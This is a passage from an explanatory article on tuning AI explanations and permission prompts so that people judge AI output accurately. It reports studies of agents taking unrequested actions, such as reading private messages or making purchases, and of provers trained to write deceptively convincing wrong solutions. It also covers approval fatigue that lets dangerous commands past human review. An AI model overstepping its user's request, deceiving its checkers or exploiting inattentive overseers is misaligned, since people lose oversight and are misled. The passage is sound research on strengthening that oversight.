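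Links to sources make an answer easier to verify, if people open them. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 American adults, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. In the table, d′ (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias) are calculated from the published rates.

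| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible.

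Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the effect differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When people had both sources and explanations, they accepted the most right answers, but also more wrong ones than with sources alone. Even with sources alone, overall accuracy was only about 53%, barely better than chance.

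A designer who relied on people's ratings would have chosen the wrong display. When Theta gave an explanation, people rated how well it justified its answer at 5.52 on a seven-point scale if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. With sources alone, the ratings were lower but differed more between right answers (4.45) and wrong ones (3.90).

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. In a smaller study where participants thought aloud, they clicked in 64% of cases, so think-aloud studies probably overstate how much people check. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question, and they may have been more careful to begin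 with.

The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and generally accurate. Links to invented or irrelevant pages could do harm, since some participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent, p = 0.002). Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Because the contradictions occurred on only three questions, some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

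Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them, which would give people a warning they could verify in seconds. The highlighting may become less useful if training on approval makes wrong arguments more consistent, as it did in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

### Agents that ask permission

People who supervise AI agents may have to make dozens of decisions in a session, and each one interrupts other work. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts, higher than the 93% it published earlier, which Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

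The company's test with planted dangerous commands supports this. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught only six, so adding their review would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked, which programmers would need to know to judge its drawbacks.

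Many users had stopped reviewing each command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may therefore be watching the work as a whole instead of reading every request.

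Prompts can also be too obscure to be worth reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

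Suppose one command in 1,000 would do $1,000 of damage, and a programmer's time costs $1 a minute. By the inequality, a check that always caught the bad command would be worth a full minute of the programmer's time, but if the prompt is so obscure that a check catches only one bad command in ten, it is worth six seconds. Prompts that describe what a command would do, as well as showing the command itself, could therefore make careful review worthwhile.

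Checking an action before accepting it has limits, because some harm comes from a combination of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A person who sees only a request to send a file may not know that the agent has copied private data into it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested plain-language prompts on 113 people outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model referred to them. A third group first wrote rules to allow, forbid or ask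 about each of four kinds of action.

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI model refers doubtful actions | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Participants reported a high sense of control in all three designs, so a designer relying on that rating would have missed the difference in blocking.

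Showing people fewer prompts did not make them stricter either. The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to the second group, which approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. A day of 18 actions is probably too short to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit in longer sessions.

Some of these approvals were not really mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but might well have welcomed. The comparison between designs is also imperfect, because Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. But people did distinguish between actions. The group that decided on everything approved 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of those it did not.

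Asking people to approve a plan instead of each command would reduce the number of decisions and show how the steps fit together. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they have found a danger in it. Planting a dangerous step in some plans, as Anthropic did with commands, would show how often people notice one. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it, so approval at the start cannot replace every later check.

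*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes ways to keep reviewers attentive over months of such work, including regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks, and monitoring whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. It also recommends that reviewers not benefit personally from approving an output. In terms of the inequality, such a benefit would reduce what they gain by catching a mistake.

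### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Awareness alone may achieve little, since DeepMind's fact-checkers overrelied on their assistant even after reading warnings that it could be wrong. The article also requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output and to disregard or override it, which gives designers more reason to make answers easy to check. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products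 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

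## Tuning explanations for accurate judgement instead of approval

An optimiser or a training run will work with any score, so a designer can replace the trust rating or the thumbs-up with a measure of how accurately people judge. In general terms, the designer chooses the display that maximises

average of S(p, y)

Here y is 1 if the AI's output was right and 0 if it was wrong, and p is the probability a person gave, after seeing the display, that the output was right. S is a proper scoring rule, one that rewards people for stating the probability they believe, such as the negative Brier score. The "display" can be 16 settings on a windshield or the billions of weights in a language model that writes explanations. The designer has to know y for at least some outputs.

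Counting correct judgements would be simpler, but it can still reward persuasion. The table uses the invented reviewer from earlier, in the version where the AI gets 90 out of 100 answers right. It assumes the reviewer gives one well-calibrated probability for all accepted answers and another for all rejected ones.

| Display | Correct judgements | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78 | 0.083 |
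| Persuasive | 87 | 0.088 |
| Informative | 85 | 0.069 |

The persuasive display ranks first on one measure and last on the other. With it, 91% of the answers the reviewer accepts are right, but so are 72% of the answers they reject. Since the AI is right 90% of the time overall, the reviewer's verdicts add little information. With the informative display, 97% of accepted answers and 62% of rejected answers are right.

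### Choosing a model that people can follow

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's performance to choose between models that were all accurate but not equally easy to follow:

1. The software trained hundreds of decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple tests, and discarded any below an accuracy threshold. For telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, the threshold was 95%.
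2. People saw one of the remaining trees and worked out its answer to eight cases. The score was the average time they took.
3. A Gaussian process, the same kind of model that tuned the windshields, predicted the time for every untried tree. The software then showed people the tree with the lowest value of predicted time minus uncertainty, and repeated the last two steps for ten rounds.

The participants, all machine-learning researchers, got faster as the rounds went on. The software selected decision trees with the fewest branching points and the shortest paths for mushrooms, and trees that used the fewest facts about each person for census records. A designer who had picked one definition of simplicity in advance could have missed the better trees on the other task.

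How quickly people can follow a model is only a partial measure of how well they understand it, and the experiment did not test whether people noticed when a tree was wrong. But the simulations support the general approach. Lage and colleagues treated one measure of simplicity as what users needed. Using a rough estimate of that measure, based on a few cases, often led to better models than using a precise calculation of a different measure.

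### Text that conveys doubt

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a language model to write paragraphs from which readers could make well-calibrated forecasts. They did this in two steps:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merged them into one, stating each claim with a confidence that matched how often it had appeared. The researchers trained the first model to write like these summaries.
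2. The model wrote new paragraphs, and a simulated reader used each one to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer.

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about which of two diseases a patient has, and its reward is the natural log of the probability the reader gives to the correct disease. If the model sounds certain and the reader puts 99% on its answer, the average reward is 0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01, or about −1.85. If it writes "60%" and the reader believes it, the average is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or about −0.67. Training therefore favours stating the 60%, even though readers who prefer confident answers might rate that explanation lower.

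Band and colleagues compared their new model with a version of the same base model, Llama 2 7B, trained only to get facts right. Both human and simulated readers made significantly better calibrated forecasts with the new model's paragraphs, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement in calibration carried over to science questions and biographies. In one biography, the model gave 75% confidence that the Formula One engineer Rory Byrne had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren.

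Band and colleagues also checked that the model was not just stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim. Its stated confidence varied widely and matched its accuracy across the range. However, the researchers told readers to ignore anything they already knew. The test therefore shows that the text conveyed how sure the model was, but not whether a doctor who combined it with their own knowledge would make better decisions.

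*LACIE* (2024) used a simpler target. A simulated listener accepted or rejected each answer, and training favoured correct answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. When people then judged trivia answers, they accepted 47% fewer wrong ones and as many right ones as before. The same change would raise d′ for the invented reviewer using the plain display from 1.10 to about 1.6. Some of the reduction may have come from the model answering "I don't know" more often when it was likely to be wrong.

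### Solutions that are easy to check

Training a model only to be correct can make its work harder to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) reports this effect with school mathematics problems. As a model from the GPT-4 family got more answers right, it began solving each problem several ways in one solution, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged its work less accurately and more slowly than before.

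Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convince it.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

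The sneaky role gives the verifier increasingly subtle mistakes to learn from. One late sneaky solution divided 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons to buy from three to four.

In the main human test, 75 people judged solutions under the 45-second limit. The researchers excluded four people whose judgements were no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds of training. By the end, they judged its work about as well as they had judged the untrained model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, so they could not have improved just by accepting more solutions.

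The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax and suggest avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tests this approach and reports solutions that looked easier to check, with no loss of accuracy, but leaves measuring the benefit to people for future work.

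People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, which was the aim of the training. This finding comes from a flawed pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results. If the finding holds, the same method can produce solutions that are easier to check or errors that are harder to spot, depending on the reward.

### Choosing when to help

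A designer can also leave the explanations unchanged and tune when people see them. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) did this for a task where people chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. The software could show nothing, an explanation only, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

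The researchers first showed 142 people these kinds of support at random. They described each decision by five facts, including the person's need for cognition and whether the AI was right, which gave 64 possible situations. A learning algorithm then found the kind of support that had led to the most correct decisions in each situation. This is called offline reinforcement learning because the algorithm learns from past records instead of experimenting on new users.

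In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, the learned policy led to more accurate decisions than always showing a recommendation and explanation. In the second, it also did better than both showing only explanations and choosing support at random. Some groups were more accurate than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people without help.

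But the researchers gave the policy information that no real system has, namely whether the AI was right. It learned to show the recommendation when the AI was right and mostly to hide it when the AI was wrong. Software with that information could have switched to the other exercise plan whenever the AI was wrong, and been right every time. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that providing this information is an unrealistic simplification. A real policy would have to use the AI's confidence instead, and its benefit would depend on how well that confidence predicted errors.

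For people with a low need for cognition, the policy sometimes offered the button when the AI was wrong. In the earlier data, this group had clicked it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering it was almost the same as offering nothing.

### Rewards for making a model predictable

Several methods from 2026 reward an explanation if a reader can use it to predict the model's behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* adds a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. A second language model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what it would have answered without the cue. Training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction, so the reasoning has to show whether the cue affected the answer.

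On one set of logic questions, the reader caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The method helped much less with ordinary changes to a question, raising accuracy by about two points. It also barely helped with cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. What models learned from cues did not transfer to ordinary changes.

A model can also earn this reward by becoming easier to predict instead of explaining itself better. The researchers checked for this with a second reader who saw only the answers. On two of the four datasets with ordinary changes, that reader improved too, and the gain came from the answers. *Self-CTRL* (2026) also proposes scoring explanations by how well they predict behaviour. It gives the example of a model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb", which is easy to explain and predict but isn't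 a good policy.

Training a model to imitate good explanations does not ensure that its own are accurate, so they still need testing. For *Would this change your answer?*, researchers edited prompts, mostly from real conversations, and recorded how a model's behaviour changed. They used the results to train one copy of an eight-billion-parameter model to predict whether an edit would change its behaviour, and another to write explanations like those from the investigations. They then tested both on a task not used in training, in which the model judged disputes after the user had stated an opinion. When asked whether removing the opinion would change its answer, the copy trained to predict said yes in 82% of the cases where the answer would have changed and 9% of those where it would not. The copy trained to explain blamed the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and 82%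 of those where it had not, so its explanations sounded candid but carried almost no information about whether the opinion had mattered. A much larger model trained to explain did better, blaming the opinion in 61% and 31% of these cases respectively.

### The cost of measuring accuracy

Given these methods, the main reason to keep using ratings is cost. A person can rate a display in seconds, but each judgement of an output is only right or wrong, and it takes many of them to estimate accuracy. If a person's true accuracy is P, the standard error of the estimate from n independent judgements is

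√(P(1 − P) / n)

With an accuracy of 70% and 10 test items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.21 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 84 items (0.21 / 0.05²). OptiCarVis showed some people 15 windshield designs. At 84 items per design, testing them all would take 1,260 judgements, or 21 hours at a minute each.

Testing each display on only ten items would often mislead an optimiser. If people's true accuracy is 70% with one display and 80% with another, the worse display will score higher about 22% of the time and tie about 18% of the time. As with the windshield ratings, luck also inflates the winner's score. If true accuracy were 70% with all 15 displays, the best score would still average about 93%. Designers should retest the winning display on new items before relying on its score.

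These figures somewhat exaggerate the difficulty, because an optimiser doesn't need an exact score for every design. A Gaussian process also uses results from similar designs to estimate each design's score. But the 84-item calculation covers only overall accuracy, and estimating the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs with similar precision would take roughly 84 right outputs and 84 wrong ones.

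### Pooling, planted errors and simulated readers

The simplest remedy is to combine judgements from many users. Nine people who judge ten items each provide 90 judgements, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 90 are equivalent to only about 47 independent judgements, and getting the equivalent of 84 would take about 16 people. Lage and colleagues found in a pilot that online workers differed too much from each other for their method to be affordable, so they had a small group of researchers try every model in a run. Having the same people use each display being compared removes much of the variation between people.

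Pooling loses some of the personalisation that made the optimiser attractive for windshields. Buçinca and colleagues compromised by learning separate policies for people with a high and a low need for cognition. Their 142 participants made about 3,400 decisions, an average of 13 for each combination of situation and support. Many individual choices in the policy must therefore have rested on weak evidence, though the policy as a whole still worked.

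In ordinary use, designers rarely know which outputs are right, but they can plant errors among the real outputs, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands and OpenAI did with bugs in code. If 2% of outputs are planted errors, a reviewer who sees 100 outputs a day will take 42 working days to judge 84 planted errors. Tuning a display on planted errors alone would produce one that makes people reject everything, so the test also needs outputs known to be right. In real work, the software must also stop any planted error that the reviewer accepts.

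Simulated readers can supply millions of judgements, and most of the language-model methods above depend on them. But the explainer may learn the simulator's weaknesses instead of learning to inform people. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately produced this failure by rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was right. They trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then retrained the verifier on the results. Later verifiers were generally harder to fool, but the pilot study found no significant improvement in human judges.

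The results also depend on the choice of simulator and reward. In the main experiment, training became unstable when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier of the same size as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. With another version of the reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions differed so much in style that the verifier could probably tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

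Band and colleagues limited the problem by penalising the model for drifting too far from its starting point, as in ordinary training on human preferences. Developers can also test explanations on a simulator not used in training. Neither measure replaces testing on people, which is affordable because only the finished explainer has to be checked. Gains with a simulator carried over to people in *LACIE* and in the studies by Band and colleagues and by Kirchner and colleagues, at least on trivia questions and school mathematics.

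### What can still go wrong

All these methods learn from questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, but people most need help with questions that nobody has settled, such as some disputed diagnoses. Kirchner and colleagues left out of their human test the problems, about a third, on which the model's sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, so the results give little evidence about the hardest problems. Designers can guard against a mismatch between the tuning questions and the ones people need help with by paying experts to settle a small set of difficult cases and keeping those cases out of the tuning.

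People also improve with practice, so an optimiser may rate a display higher just because people saw it later. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, one person who took the same quiz ten times became about two seconds faster, which the researchers considered small compared with the differences between models. Practice may have mattered more among DeepMind's fact-checkers. Designers can see how much of a gain comes from practice by continuing to show people the original display among the new ones.

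A proper scoring rule reduces the advantage of deferring to an AI that is usually right, but it still rewards deferring to one that is well calibrated. The readers in Band and colleagues' study, who set aside their own knowledge, could score well by repeating the confidence expressed in the text. Readers who do this will also be wrong on any kind of question where the AI's confidence is wrong.

Deciding accurately with an AI's help is also different from being skilled at the task. In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more about exercise from a policy tuned for learning than from one tuned for accuracy. The second experiment did not reproduce this result, so it is unclear how much of one goal a designer has to give up for the other.

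### Trust as a minimum

Trust still matters if people will abandon a tool they distrust. A designer can allow for this by setting a minimum:

maximise the average of S(p, y), subject to average trust ≥ T

Lage and colleagues set a minimum for model accuracy, and every tree had to meet it before they searched for the easiest one to follow. If trust is the minimum instead, trust ratings remain useful because they are easy to collect, but trust above T does not improve a display's score.

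Suppose users give the plain display a trust rating of 3.4 out of 5, the informative one 3.7 and the persuasive one 4.3. A designer who maximises trust will choose the persuasive display. A designer who only requires a minimum rating of 3.5 will choose the informative display, which meets the minimum and has the best Brier score. Raising the minimum to 4 would leave only the persuasive display, so designers should base the minimum, T, on evidence about when people stop using the tool or start rejecting its correct answers.

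An optimiser can apply the minimum by multiplying each untried design's expected gain in score by the probability that the design will reach T. A design with an expected gain of 0.03 and a 40% chance of reaching T gets 0.012, so it ranks below one with a gain of 0.02 and a 90% chance, which gets 0.018. Adding accuracy to the list of objectives instead would protect less well, because the persuasive display has the highest trust and would therefore stay on the Pareto front.

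The minimum may not reduce accuracy much. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, the policy tuned for accuracy led to better decisions than the standard display, with no significant difference in trust. In the first experiment, people who trusted the AI more tended to accept more of its wrong advice, although the correlation was only marginal among those with a high need for cognition.
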